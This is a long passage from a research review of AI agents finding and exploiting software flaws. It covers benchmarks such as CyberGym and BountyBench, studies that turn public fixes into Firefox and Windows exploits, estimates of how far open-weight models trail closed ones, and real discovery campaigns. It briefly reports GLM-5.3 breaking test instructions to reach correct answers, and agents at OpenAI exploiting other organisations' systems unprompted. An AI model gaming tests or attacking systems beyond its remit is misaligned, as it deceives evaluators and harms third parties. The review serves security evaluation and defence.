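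The averages also weight all five projects equally, although one is very large and four are small. On the large project, the Chromium browser, the four fine-tuned models had 70–79% recall and 83–90% precision. Gemini found 91% of Chromium's security reports, but its precision was only 9%. It found roughly 400 security reports in the test set and raised 3,900 false alarms. DistilGPT-2, the fine-tuned model with the highest recall, found about 345 with fewer than 70 false alarms.

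The fine-tuned models had 371 security reports to learn from in Chromium, but only 24 to 82 in each of the smaller projects, where they missed most of the security reports. Past reports therefore seem to be valuable training data when a project has enough of them. Soltaniani and colleagues also note that a small model works at least ten times faster and can run on an organisation's own computers, so sensitive reports need not leave the organisation.

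Judging whether a bug-bounty report is valid is harder. Zheng and colleagues gave models disclosed HackerOne reports and asked them to predict the reviewers' decisions. GPT-5 identified 27.5% of the invalid reports and DeepSeek identified 43.9%, but only about a third of the reports each model flagged as invalid were invalid. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, identified 42.5% of the invalid reports, and 61% of the reports it flagged were invalid.

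Overall accuracy obscures the models' tendency to accept invalid reports, because most disclosed reports are valid. A program that accepted every report would have been right 86% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5, 79% for DeepSeek and 88% for RoBERTa. Most of the reports that HackerOne receives are invalid, so the same tendency would cause far more mistakes there.

Many of the errors involved information missing from the text, such as the programme's scope or evidence in a screenshot. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better when they also received a list of the reasons reviewers reject reports about leaked information. Knowing the programme's rules may therefore matter as much in this task as knowing about security.

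### Training on flaws that a program can confirm

Fine-tuning on labelled text teaches a model to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. Some developers now train agents on tasks where a program can run the software to confirm that a flaw is present. The agent works on a whole project, as it would in practice, and its success does not depend on whether somebody labelled a function correctly.

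Lbath, Suri and colleagues applied this idea to defence in *CyberForge* (2026). They planted 1,034 flaws in 80 real software projects, confirmed each one automatically, and trained open-weight models on successful repairs. Because the flaws are planted, the supply of training tasks doesn't depend on how many flaws people disclose. The old records still contributed, since some of the planted flaws imitate historical ones.

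All six combinations of model and training material improved on SEC-bench, a set of 150 repair tasks, by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points. The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, went from 58.0% to 72.7%. The models also improved on flaws in three programming languages absent from the training, although by as little as 0.2 points in one case. These tests measured repair, so they do not show that the models became better at discovering flaws.

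Much of what the models learned seems to have been working habits. The 12-billion-parameter model checked its repair in only 21% of tasks before training and in 83% afterwards. Its success rate on the tasks where it checked hardly changed, so the gain came from checking more often. The 31-billion-parameter model already checked nearly all its work before training, and training improved the repairs themselves.

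Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger training run for two general-purpose models. The training covered programming, office work, visual design and reproducing known flaws in real projects. Xiaomi calls the last of these a foundational skill for offensive security and reports that both models' scores on its own cybersecurity test rose steadily during training.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from the security tasks. Over the same run, the larger model's score on a programming test rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller one's from 48.7 to 65.7. Better programming alone could have made the models better at security. Reproducing a flaw from a description is also a different task from finding one that nobody has described.

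### Why agents succeed where fine-tuned models fail

Agents have found real zero-days, while many of the fine-tuned models could hardly tell flawed code from fixed code. These results are compatible because the conditions were very different. The code experiments fine-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Each model had to judge a piece of code without looking anything up or running anything. An agent can look up what it needs and check its guesses before it reports anything, so it can discard many of the wrong ones.

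The studies do not show which of these differences matters most. CWE-Trace suggests that supplying more code is not enough, at least for weaker models. The CyberForge results show the importance of general ability more clearly. The 31-billion-parameter model solved 58.0% of the repair tasks before any specialised training, while the 12-billion-parameter model solved only 16.7% after it. The training helped both models but left a large gap between them.

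Anthropic likewise attributes the skill of Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release, to general coding ability. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The general training data of large models probably includes many advisories, security fixes and disclosed bounty reports, which may have contributed to this ability.

Separate training on vulnerability records, however, appears to add little to a model's ability to recognise a flaw in code. The records have been more useful for ranking code by risk and sorting reports, and they can supply real flaws for agents to practise on. None of these experiments trained one of the strongest models further on CVE records or bounty reports and compared its performance as an agent with and without that training. The records' value to the most capable systems therefore remains unmeasured, as does the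 value of the private reports at the centre of the HackerOne dispute. There is no evidence yet that a developer needs those private reports to build an agent that finds flaws.

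## Controlled tests of finding flaws and of attacking published ones

Controlled tests use software with known flaws, so researchers can count the ones an agent misses. Some tests give the agent only the code, which is closest to searching for a zero-day. Others also provide a description like the one in a CVE record, or the fix itself, and so measure how well an agent could attack people who have not yet updated.

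### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. Several leading developers, including Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai, now report scores on this test when they release a model.

In CyberGym's main task, the agent receives a project's code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. Half the projects have more than 387,000 lines of code. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program and retry when an input fails. A grading program then runs the final input on the code from before and after the fix, with added checks that stop the program if it misuses memory. The input counts only if the old version crashes and the new one does not. An agent therefore cannot pass by calling everything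 flawed, as some of the fine-tuned models did. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

In the 2025 tests, the best model without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the tasks. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% at its highest reasoning setting. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has since become open-weight, scored 84.5% in August 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

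That rise is very large, but the model that scored 84.5% had a description that usually gives the approximate location and cause of the flaw. CyberGym also has a harder version in which the agent gets only the code. GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of cases in that version, compared with 9.4% with the description. Later models would presumably do much better on both versions, but their scores on the main task do not show how often they would find the flaws unaided.

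Wang and colleagues also tested discovery directly by running two models on the latest versions of 431 projects, supplying only the code. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 distinct zero-days. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 zero-days, 4 of which GPT-4.1 had also found. The researchers conclude that the main task is a reliable proxy for real-world ability because the model that scored higher on it also found more zero-days, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence for that conclusion.

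The agents found another nine zero-days by accident while trying to reproduce known flaws. They produced 759 inputs that crashed even the fixed versions. Only 35 of these still crashed the latest versions, and manual analysis reduced them to nine distinct flaws. The number of crashes can therefore greatly exceed the number of new flaws.

Every flaw in CyberGym comes from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, so a high score is no evidence that an agent can find flaws that fuzzers miss. The flaws are memory errors and similar faults in programs written mostly in C and C++. Wang and colleagues excluded flaws whose fixes came with too little explanation, which probably made the main task easier than working from a typical public record.

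The test also accepts only one flaw per task, so an agent that triggers a different flaw in the same code fails, and nobody knows how many other flaws the code contains. Together, the eleven models tested in 2025 solved 27.2% of the tasks, about 1.5 times as many as the best model alone, so one agent may be able to trigger a known flaw that another misses.

### Memorisation, practice and cheating

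All these flaws were public before the tests, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

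None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. But the newer groups had only 88 to 142 flaws, and each model solved between 4 and 11 of them, so the test could easily miss a real effect. GPT-4.1's rate did fall by almost half on the newer flaws. The check is also hard to repeat on the high scores of 2026, because the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025 and the training data of recent models may extend past that date.

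Practice can also raise a model's score. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from later training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, while the model card describes the ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. Both accounts could be true. The gain suggests that training on tasks a program can check is effective even for a strong model, although, as with Xiaomi's models, some of it may come from better programming ability. A model that has practised tasks like CyberGym's may also score better on that test than on other security work.

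Some correct answers mean little because the model broke the rules to get them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in one set of tests and succeeded at multi-stage attacks in another. CyberGym's comparison of two versions rules out some false successes, but grading only the final answer doesn't show whether the model followed the rules.

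Newer tests cover more of the work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on finding, proving and repairing flaws, using 920 real flaws from 139 projects.

### Flaws with prices and planted flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) tests agents on 40 flaws that earned bug bounties of $10 to $30,485. An agent may have to detect a flaw without knowing what it is, exploit one that the researchers describe, or repair it. The researchers then add up the bounties for the tasks it completes.

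With up to three attempts per task, the best agent at detection succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks, worth $3,720. The best success rate was 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for repair. These results are from 2025 and well out of date, but they match CyberGym's in that agents did far better once they were told what the flaw was. The dollar values roughly measure how much each flaw mattered to the organisation that paid. They don't predict income, since a real bounty hunter would also have to report the flaw first, and a few large awards can dominate the total.

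Neither test measures how much an agent finds in a large program with many flaws. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge came closer, because its organisers knew how many flaws they had planted in the software. In the August 2025 finals, systems built by seven teams searched and repaired the software without human help. According to DARPA's announcement, they found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters, and repaired 43. They also found 18 zero-days that the organisers had not planted, and repaired 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

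The seven systems found the 54 flaws between them, so the recall of any one system was probably lower. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, which is one reason Lbath and colleagues treat them only as supporting evidence. The 18 zero-days avoid that problem, but the total number there were to find is unknown.

### Attacks that start from a CVE record

An early experiment showed how much the description in a CVE record could help an attacker. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 published flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the CVE description, but only one without it. Every other model they tested failed on all 15, even with the description.

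Fifteen flaws are too few to establish a general success rate, but the drop from 13 successes to 1 on the same flaws is too large to be due to chance. The agent probably didn't succeed by recalling the flaws from training, because 11 of them became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited 9 of those. In 2024, the agent could exploit most of these flaws when given information about them, but seldom without it.

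A year later, Ullah and colleagues tried the same thing on a larger scale in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025). Their system, CVE-GENIE, uses cooperating agents that start from a CVE record and try to produce an exploit that a program can verify. It succeeded for 428 of 841 flaws published in 2024 and 2025, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. It is meant to give researchers reproducible examples, which the training datasets mostly lack. The result also means that a substantial share of public records contain or lead to enough information for automated reproduction. To use an exploit verified in a test environment, an attacker still has to find a machine that runs the vulnerable version and get past its other defences.

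### Attacks that start from the fix

The fix can help an attacker more than the description does, because it shows which code changed. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 did much better with the fix and the location of the crash than with the description alone. For open-source software, the fix is often public before any user can install it, so even careful users are exposed until the software's maker releases an update.

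Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly models could turn such fixes into exploits. It used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs scripts from websites and 21 fixes to the core of Microsoft Windows. For Firefox, the models got the changed source code but no advisory. For Windows, whose source code is private, they got the compiled program from before and after the fix, along with Microsoft's short public advisory. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

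The researchers counted two kinds of success. The easier was triggering the flaw and crashing the program. The harder was a working exploit, which for Firefox meant running the attacker's code and for Windows meant giving an ordinary user account full control. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic treats building a working exploit as a separate ability. In its own testing, the company was most worried that Mythos Preview could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

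| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, crash | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows, crash | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows, full control | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were fairly close at causing crashes but differed greatly in their ability to build exploits. A test that stops at the crash, as CyberGym does, can therefore make two models look similar when one is much more dangerous. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When the researchers repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

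On Firefox, Mythos Preview caused its first crash in about 12 minutes, finished its first exploit in just under an hour and had all eight in roughly 12 hours. The median gap between a fix's publication and its release was 19 days. On Windows, the 18 crashes took up to six hours and cost about $2,200. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. These times favour the model because they count the fastest of three attempts and assume that work on all the flaws starts at once.

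Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator could turn a month of fixes into exploits in "a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars. Their own figures are higher, at about 12 hours for the Firefox exploits and nearly $16,000 for the Windows ones. The operator would also need a model as capable as Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic restricts access. Still, the Windows flaws became public after every tested model's training data ended, so the Windows results are unlikely to come from memory.

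Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". The ratings reflect what human attackers find worthwhile, and organisations that use them to decide which updates can wait may need to reconsider.

The Firefox test used only the browser's script-running component, without the full browser's protections. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, tested GLM-5.3 against the full browser. By then, anyone could download the model. It had only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, so that a visit to a malicious page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's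 computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

That price covers one more attack after the setup is done. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic copy of the setting without internet access. An attacker could skip some of that work, so a first attack would probably cost an amount between the two figures.

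The fixes alone were also not enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox, because every such attack needed the same unpublished second flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The six successes are therefore not fully independent. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the repair to make similar attacks harder. Attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed despite a similar budget of around $100,000, though Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

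Both browsers now receive updates every week, more often than most software. For Windows, Anthropic used Microsoft's automatic update service as its comparison. That service takes about seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Attackers who wrote an exploit in two days would have time to use it in either case. But both studies measured only the writing of exploits. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers also have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Lbath and colleagues found that the time between disclosure and recorded attacks had not shortened by late 2026.

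### How far open-weight models trail

The Epoch AI result raises the question of how long an ability takes to spread from closed models to models anyone can run. Researchers usually estimate this by taking the newest open-weight model, finding the closed model that performs about equally well, and counting the months between their releases.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested two generations of the GLM models, beginning with *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used both short tasks and simulated networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry at Epoch AI used an index of security ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months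 behind on cyber*. Lbath and colleagues compared scores on twelve security benchmarks.

| Estimate by | Open-weight models | Basis | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | exploits for browser flaws | about 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | its own evaluations | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | up to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | security index | 6–7 |
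| Lbath and colleagues | record-setting models since 2024 | twelve benchmarks | about 8 (5.4–10.0) |

In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. If both models had 410 independent attempts, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, more than twice the difference itself. The true margin is probably larger, because repeated attempts on the same flaw are not independent. The test therefore cannot show which model is better at building exploits. The estimated four-month delay runs from April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners, to August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, which does not, reached about the same estimate.

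The estimates in the table differ partly because they cover different periods. Lbath and colleagues fitted a single delay to scores since 2024. AISI estimated from internal tests that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, and from its tests in 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. If the gap has narrowed, an average over the whole period will be longer than the current delay.

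Results also depend on the length of the task. AISI's 70 short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw or analysing a compiled program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels. AISI's simulated networks require an agent to carry out a whole attack. One of them has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall on long tasks for lack of persistence rather than security skill.

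These networks have no defenders who respond, no security tools that interfere, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Two models that do equally well on them could perform differently against an organisation that is watching for attacks.

The estimated delay also depends on which tests are included. On CyberGym alone, GLM-5.3 was ahead of Fable 5, which would imply no delay behind that model. On Barry's index, published two months later, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A broad index is less likely to overstate a model's general ability if its developer has concentrated on a few well-known tests.

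Public tests may generally overstate how well open-weight models compare with closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests of general ability and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It is uncertain whether this holds for security. AISI used its own tasks, so such a bias would have made its estimate of the delay longer than the twelve-benchmark one. Its estimate was shorter, so the difference in periods may matter more.

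Some features of the tests exaggerate the delay instead. AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Researchers also often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform worse than the original, according to the LessWrong analysis.

Security skills do not seem to be spreading much faster or slower than other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average delay of four months for general ability in early 2026, which is within the range of the estimates for security skills.

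Even with a perfect comparison of the models, the length of each delay would depend on which dates are used. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model, so counting to the release of the weights instead of the announcement adds half a month. Closed models also exist inside a company before anyone else can use them, so every delay in the table would be longer if counted from the day a developer first has an ability.

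Lbath and colleagues made another estimate from documented cases of agents finding flaws in real software without human intervention. They measured the delay between the first system of any kind to reach a given standard and the first open-weight one. It was about 10 months for agents whose findings were mostly correct and about 14 months for agents as precise as a human expert. These figures are upper limits, because somebody has to obtain a model, build an agent around it, find flaws and publish the results before the ability appears in the record.

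## What agents have found in real software

Campaigns on real software show whether an agent can find new flaws, rather than the known ones used in controlled tests. Their results are hard to compare because one developer may count every piece of code that an agent flagged, while another counts only the reports that a software maker accepted.

### A scale for comparing the claims

Lbath and colleagues rate each published result on how much of the work the agent did alone, how often its findings were correct, and how good the evidence is. The autonomy scale starts at A0, where the system contributes nothing. At A1 it advises a person, and at A2 it carries out specific steps that a person sets. Agents occupy the top three levels. At A3 they work with some human help, at A4 they work on a given target with none, and at A5 they also choose their targets.

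The correctness scale measures precision, as judged by whoever receives the findings, such as a maintainer or an independent reviewer:

- C0: most of the findings are wrong.
- C1, "capable": most are right.
- C2, "expert": they are right as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published a rate for experts.
- C3: the agent has expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

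A result at C0 doesn't count towards the autonomy level, so an agent can't reach A4 by producing many false reports without help. Evidence is rated E1 if only the agent's builder vouches for the result, E2 if the builder gives details others can check, and E3 if an independent party confirmed it.

Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models did most of the scoring, including for Anthropic's own results. Two of the survey's authors then checked every step against its sources. They agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of 107 of the 119 steps they kept. They had agreed on only 10 of 16 in an earlier trial, after which they spelled out their rules and had the agents score everything again.

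The table shows the main steps in discovery since 2025.

| Date | Agent and target | Autonomy | Correctness | Share correct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | RepoAudit, code projects | A3 | C2 | 94% | E2 |
| June 2025 | XBOW, websites | A4 | C1 | 72% | E1 |
| August 2025 | research agent, Android apps | A4 | C2 | 97% | E2 |
| April 2026 | agent using Kimi K2.5 (open-weight), Chrome | A4 | C1 | – | E3 |
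| May 2026 | Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | A4 | C2 | 96% | E3 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, open-source projects | A4 | C3 | 90.6% | E3 |
| October 2026 | agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight), one web service | A4 | C2 | 94.5% | E2 |

Agents were therefore finding flaws without human help by June 2025, and with an expert's precision by August 2025. The June date is weaker because it depends on XBOW's own report, and XBOW's staff read the findings before sending them. Without that result, unattended discovery would also date from August. The first independently confirmed unattended step came in April 2026. Lbath and colleagues date A5 to July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI found and exploited unknown flaws in other organisations' systems without anyone directing them to.

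### The first campaigns

Google's Big Sleep was one of the first agents to plan its own search. In late 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a database program used in billions of devices. According to DailyBot's *Agent harnesses are the new CI*, Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had missed the flaw, which was in a development version and never reached an official release. The discovery shows that an agent can find something a fuzzer missed, which CyberGym cannot test, but one flaw is not enough to establish a success rate.

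In mid-2025 Big Sleep found a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Google said that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they might soon have exploited it. The company called this the first time an AI agent had directly prevented a flaw from being exploited, a claim that depends on Google's own information about the attackers.

By October 2026, Big Sleep had reported 87 flaws, and software makers had fixed 82 of them, according to Lbath and colleagues. Makers seldom fix flaws that aren't real, so at least 94% of the reported flaws were probably real. But Lbath and colleagues class these as curated reports, so the figure reflects Google's selection as well as the agent's precision.

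XBOW sells automated penetration tests. It entered its agent, also called XBOW, in bounty programmes on HackerOne, where the agent attacked live websites without seeing their source code and reached first place in the US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes about 1,060 submissions. The programmes had reached a verdict on 886 of them:

- 130 were real and already fixed.
- 303 were accepted, mostly by programmes that acknowledged the flaw but did not go on to fix it.
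- 208 were duplicates of earlier reports.
- 209 were "informative", meaning that the programme saw nothing it needed to fix.
- 36 were "not applicable", and XBOW's own team had closed most of these.

The 72% in the table counts the first three groups as genuine, including duplicates, which suggest that the agent was right but not that it found anything new. Only 49% of the 886 reports were both accepted and new. Excluding duplicates from the total as well raises that share to 64%. Some of the "informative" reports may also describe real flaws, because many came from programmes whose rules excluded that kind of flaw. XBOW also states in its post that programme owners confirmed every submission, but its own counts contradict this.

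XBOW put each finding through an automatic check. To check for cross-site scripting, for example, a browser visited the site to see whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credited the agent's success to these checks and said there were "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" that report a flaw, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Some of the checks use a language model themselves, according to XBOW. People also helped to work out which sites each programme allowed the agent to attack. They sometimes got this wrong, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules prohibited automatic scanners.

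The first result at expert precision without human help came two months later. *Agentic Discovery and Validation of Android App Vulnerabilities* (Wang, 2025) reported 104 real zero-days in 169 Android apps. Lbath and colleagues state that 97% of the agent's reports were correct, which would mean only about three were false. The agent produced a working proof for 57 of the flaws, including one of medium severity in an app with more than 10 million installations.

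The rise from 72% to 97% does not measure two months of progress, because the two results were judged differently. XBOW sent its reports to organisations that could reject a real flaw because it was outside their rules or not worth fixing. The Android result comes from the researchers themselves, who gave details that others can check.

### Code that experts had already searched

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Its 22 May 2026 update on Project Glasswing includes three totals that measure different things.

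| Total | What it counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| 23,019 | everything the model reported as a flaw | the model |
| 6,202 | the findings it rated high or critical | the model |
| 1,752 | the high or critical findings that somebody had assessed | six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |

Of the 1,752 assessed findings, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity.

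The 23,019 findings are candidates, so the number measures the model's output rather than how many flaws it found. The 6,202 figure also depends on the model's estimate of how much harm each flaw could do. Only the assessed findings provide evidence of precision. The 1,587 confirmed flaws are about 7% of the candidates, mainly because nobody had yet checked most of the others.

Most of the unchecked findings rated high or critical are probably real too, if the assessed ones are typical. Anthropic does not explain how it chose which findings to assess first. If the reviewers began with the most convincing ones, the rate for the rest will be lower. The update also gives no rate for the 16,817 candidates rated medium or low, so the 90.6% may not hold for all 23,019. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% to project that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 severe flaws, which also assumes that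 the assessed findings are typical.

Another widely quoted total, more than ten thousand high or critical flaws, refers to different software. It comes from about 50 partner organisations, most of which searched their own products. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. The partners are good judges of their findings because they know their own systems well, but the update doesn't give what share of all their findings were real.

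One of the flaws from the open-source scan was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site could have passed as the real one.

Mozilla also tested the model and, according to Anthropic, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla knows the code and chose to fix the flaws, so they are very likely real. But calculating the model's precision would also require the number of findings that Mozilla rejected. The increase may reflect a longer or more thorough search as well as a better model. Lbath and colleagues cite Mozilla's account as evidence for level A3, at which people still do some of the work on each target.

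### Open-weight agents

Open-weight models have found flaws in well-tested software too. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFlow, a system that automatically redesigns the harness, the program that coordinates a group of agents and gives them their tools. Using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, AgentFlow found ten zero-days in Google Chrome. Two were critical and could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the closed environment in which a browser runs code from websites.

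According to Lbath and colleagues, the Chrome team confirmed the flaws, which is strong evidence that the agent can find serious flaws in a difficult target. The confirmation is less informative about precision, because ten correct reports could have come with few false ones or many. Lbath and colleagues rate the result C1.

The first open-weight result rated C2 is 94.5%, from October 2026. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on one web service that passes requests to language models. The service's code was public but its flaws were not, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Each combination searched about 150 files twice.

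The share of false security reports ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%, and the best combination produced the figure of 94.5% correct reports. The best of 24 results tends to look better than it is. With about 50 real flaws per run, 5.5% is also only about three false reports, so a few different verdicts would change the figure noticeably. The best combination used the later of two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 26.3% of the earlier version's reports were false. However, other combinations came close. GPT-5.6 Sol had 5.9% false reports, and Qwen 3.8, which has only 27 billion parameters, had 8.8%.

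Each model first checked its own findings and dropped those it no longer classed as real. A model from a different family then read the code, and a proof of concept had to work on a local copy of the software. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted unresolved findings as false, which made the test stricter.

But no maintainer judged the results as a whole. A working proof of concept shows that the code behaves incorrectly, but the service's owner may already block the attack elsewhere or consider the risk acceptable. Maintainers of other projects have accepted findings from the same process, and some of those findings now have CVE records.

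The instructions given to a model also affected the results. The open-weight GLM-5.1 found 30.5 real flaws per run with a minimal request and 71.5 with detailed security guidance, while GPT-5.5 improved only from 80 to 86.5. A campaign's result therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and a poor harness may make a weaker model look much worse than it is.

### Developers as judges of their own agents

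Most of these results come from people who built the agent or sell access to it, and they have an obvious interest in high numbers. Lbath and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing every result supported only by the builder's own claims. This moved the date of the first unattended discovery from June to August 2025 but did not change the highest ratings for discovery.

Outsiders have also assessed the findings of several agents. Bounty programmes assessed XBOW's reports, and Chrome's developers assessed the Kimi agent's. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, which anyone can sign up to use. At wolfSSL, 97% of model-written reports were confirmed.

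These checks are evidence against developers inventing good results, but they don't remove selection bias, because a developer still decides which software to search, which findings to send for review and whether to publish. A company whose agent spent a month finding nothing has little reason to announce it. The published shares are therefore better evidence of what agents can do in favourable conditions than of what a typical user would get.

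Mythos Preview's 90.6% only just qualifies as "expert". Where nobody has published a rate for human experts, the threshold is by convention about nine correct findings in ten. Even if the 1,752 assessed findings were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be slightly below 90%.

### How severe the flaws are

Real vulnerabilities are not always serious. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 statement by Stenberg, curl's maintainer, that the new findings in curl were mostly of low or medium severity. Anthropic, however, reports thousands of high- and critical-severity findings.

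Anthropic's own figures support part of the objection. Of the 1,587 findings that reviewers confirmed as real, 493 (31%) were less severe than the model had estimated. Galea Curmi and Wilde also learned from maintainers that models typically overstate severity. They explain that a model reading source code cannot see protections outside it, such as a firewall or a limit on how many requests a user may send.

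The two accounts are less contradictory than they seem. Mythos Preview rated 73% of its 23,019 candidates as medium or low severity, so a maintainer who receives findings of every kind should expect mostly minor ones. If Anthropic's projection is right, about 17% of the candidates are real and severe, which still amounts to thousands of flaws across more than 1,000 projects. Curl is only one of many projects that agents have searched, and its mix of flaws may differ from that of other projects.

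Over 90 days, the bug-bounty programme owners who received XBOW's reports rated 54 of them critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so about a third were critical or high.

The flaws agents find do not seem to be less serious than those found by people. In the CVE records of 2026, Lbath and colleagues found that flaws credited to an AI system were rated high or critical about as often as other flaws recorded by the same issuers. This comparison covers only the small minority of records that name an AI system, and developers may be more likely to publicise an agent's role when the flaw is serious.

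The evidence therefore supports the claim that agents find many severe flaws, but it does not show that a model's severity rating for any particular flaw is correct. An organisation that relies on these ratings will treat some minor flaws as emergencies.

### What the agents miss

None of the campaigns measured recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contained. The correctness ratings therefore reflect only precision, which indicates how much human review the reports will need.

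Galea Curmi and Wilde's 24 combinations together found 265 distinct security flaws. The share of these that each combination found is a partial measure of its recall. It overstates true recall because the total leaves out flaws that every combination missed.

| Combination | Flaws found in two runs | Share of 265 | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 160 | 60% | 15.0% |
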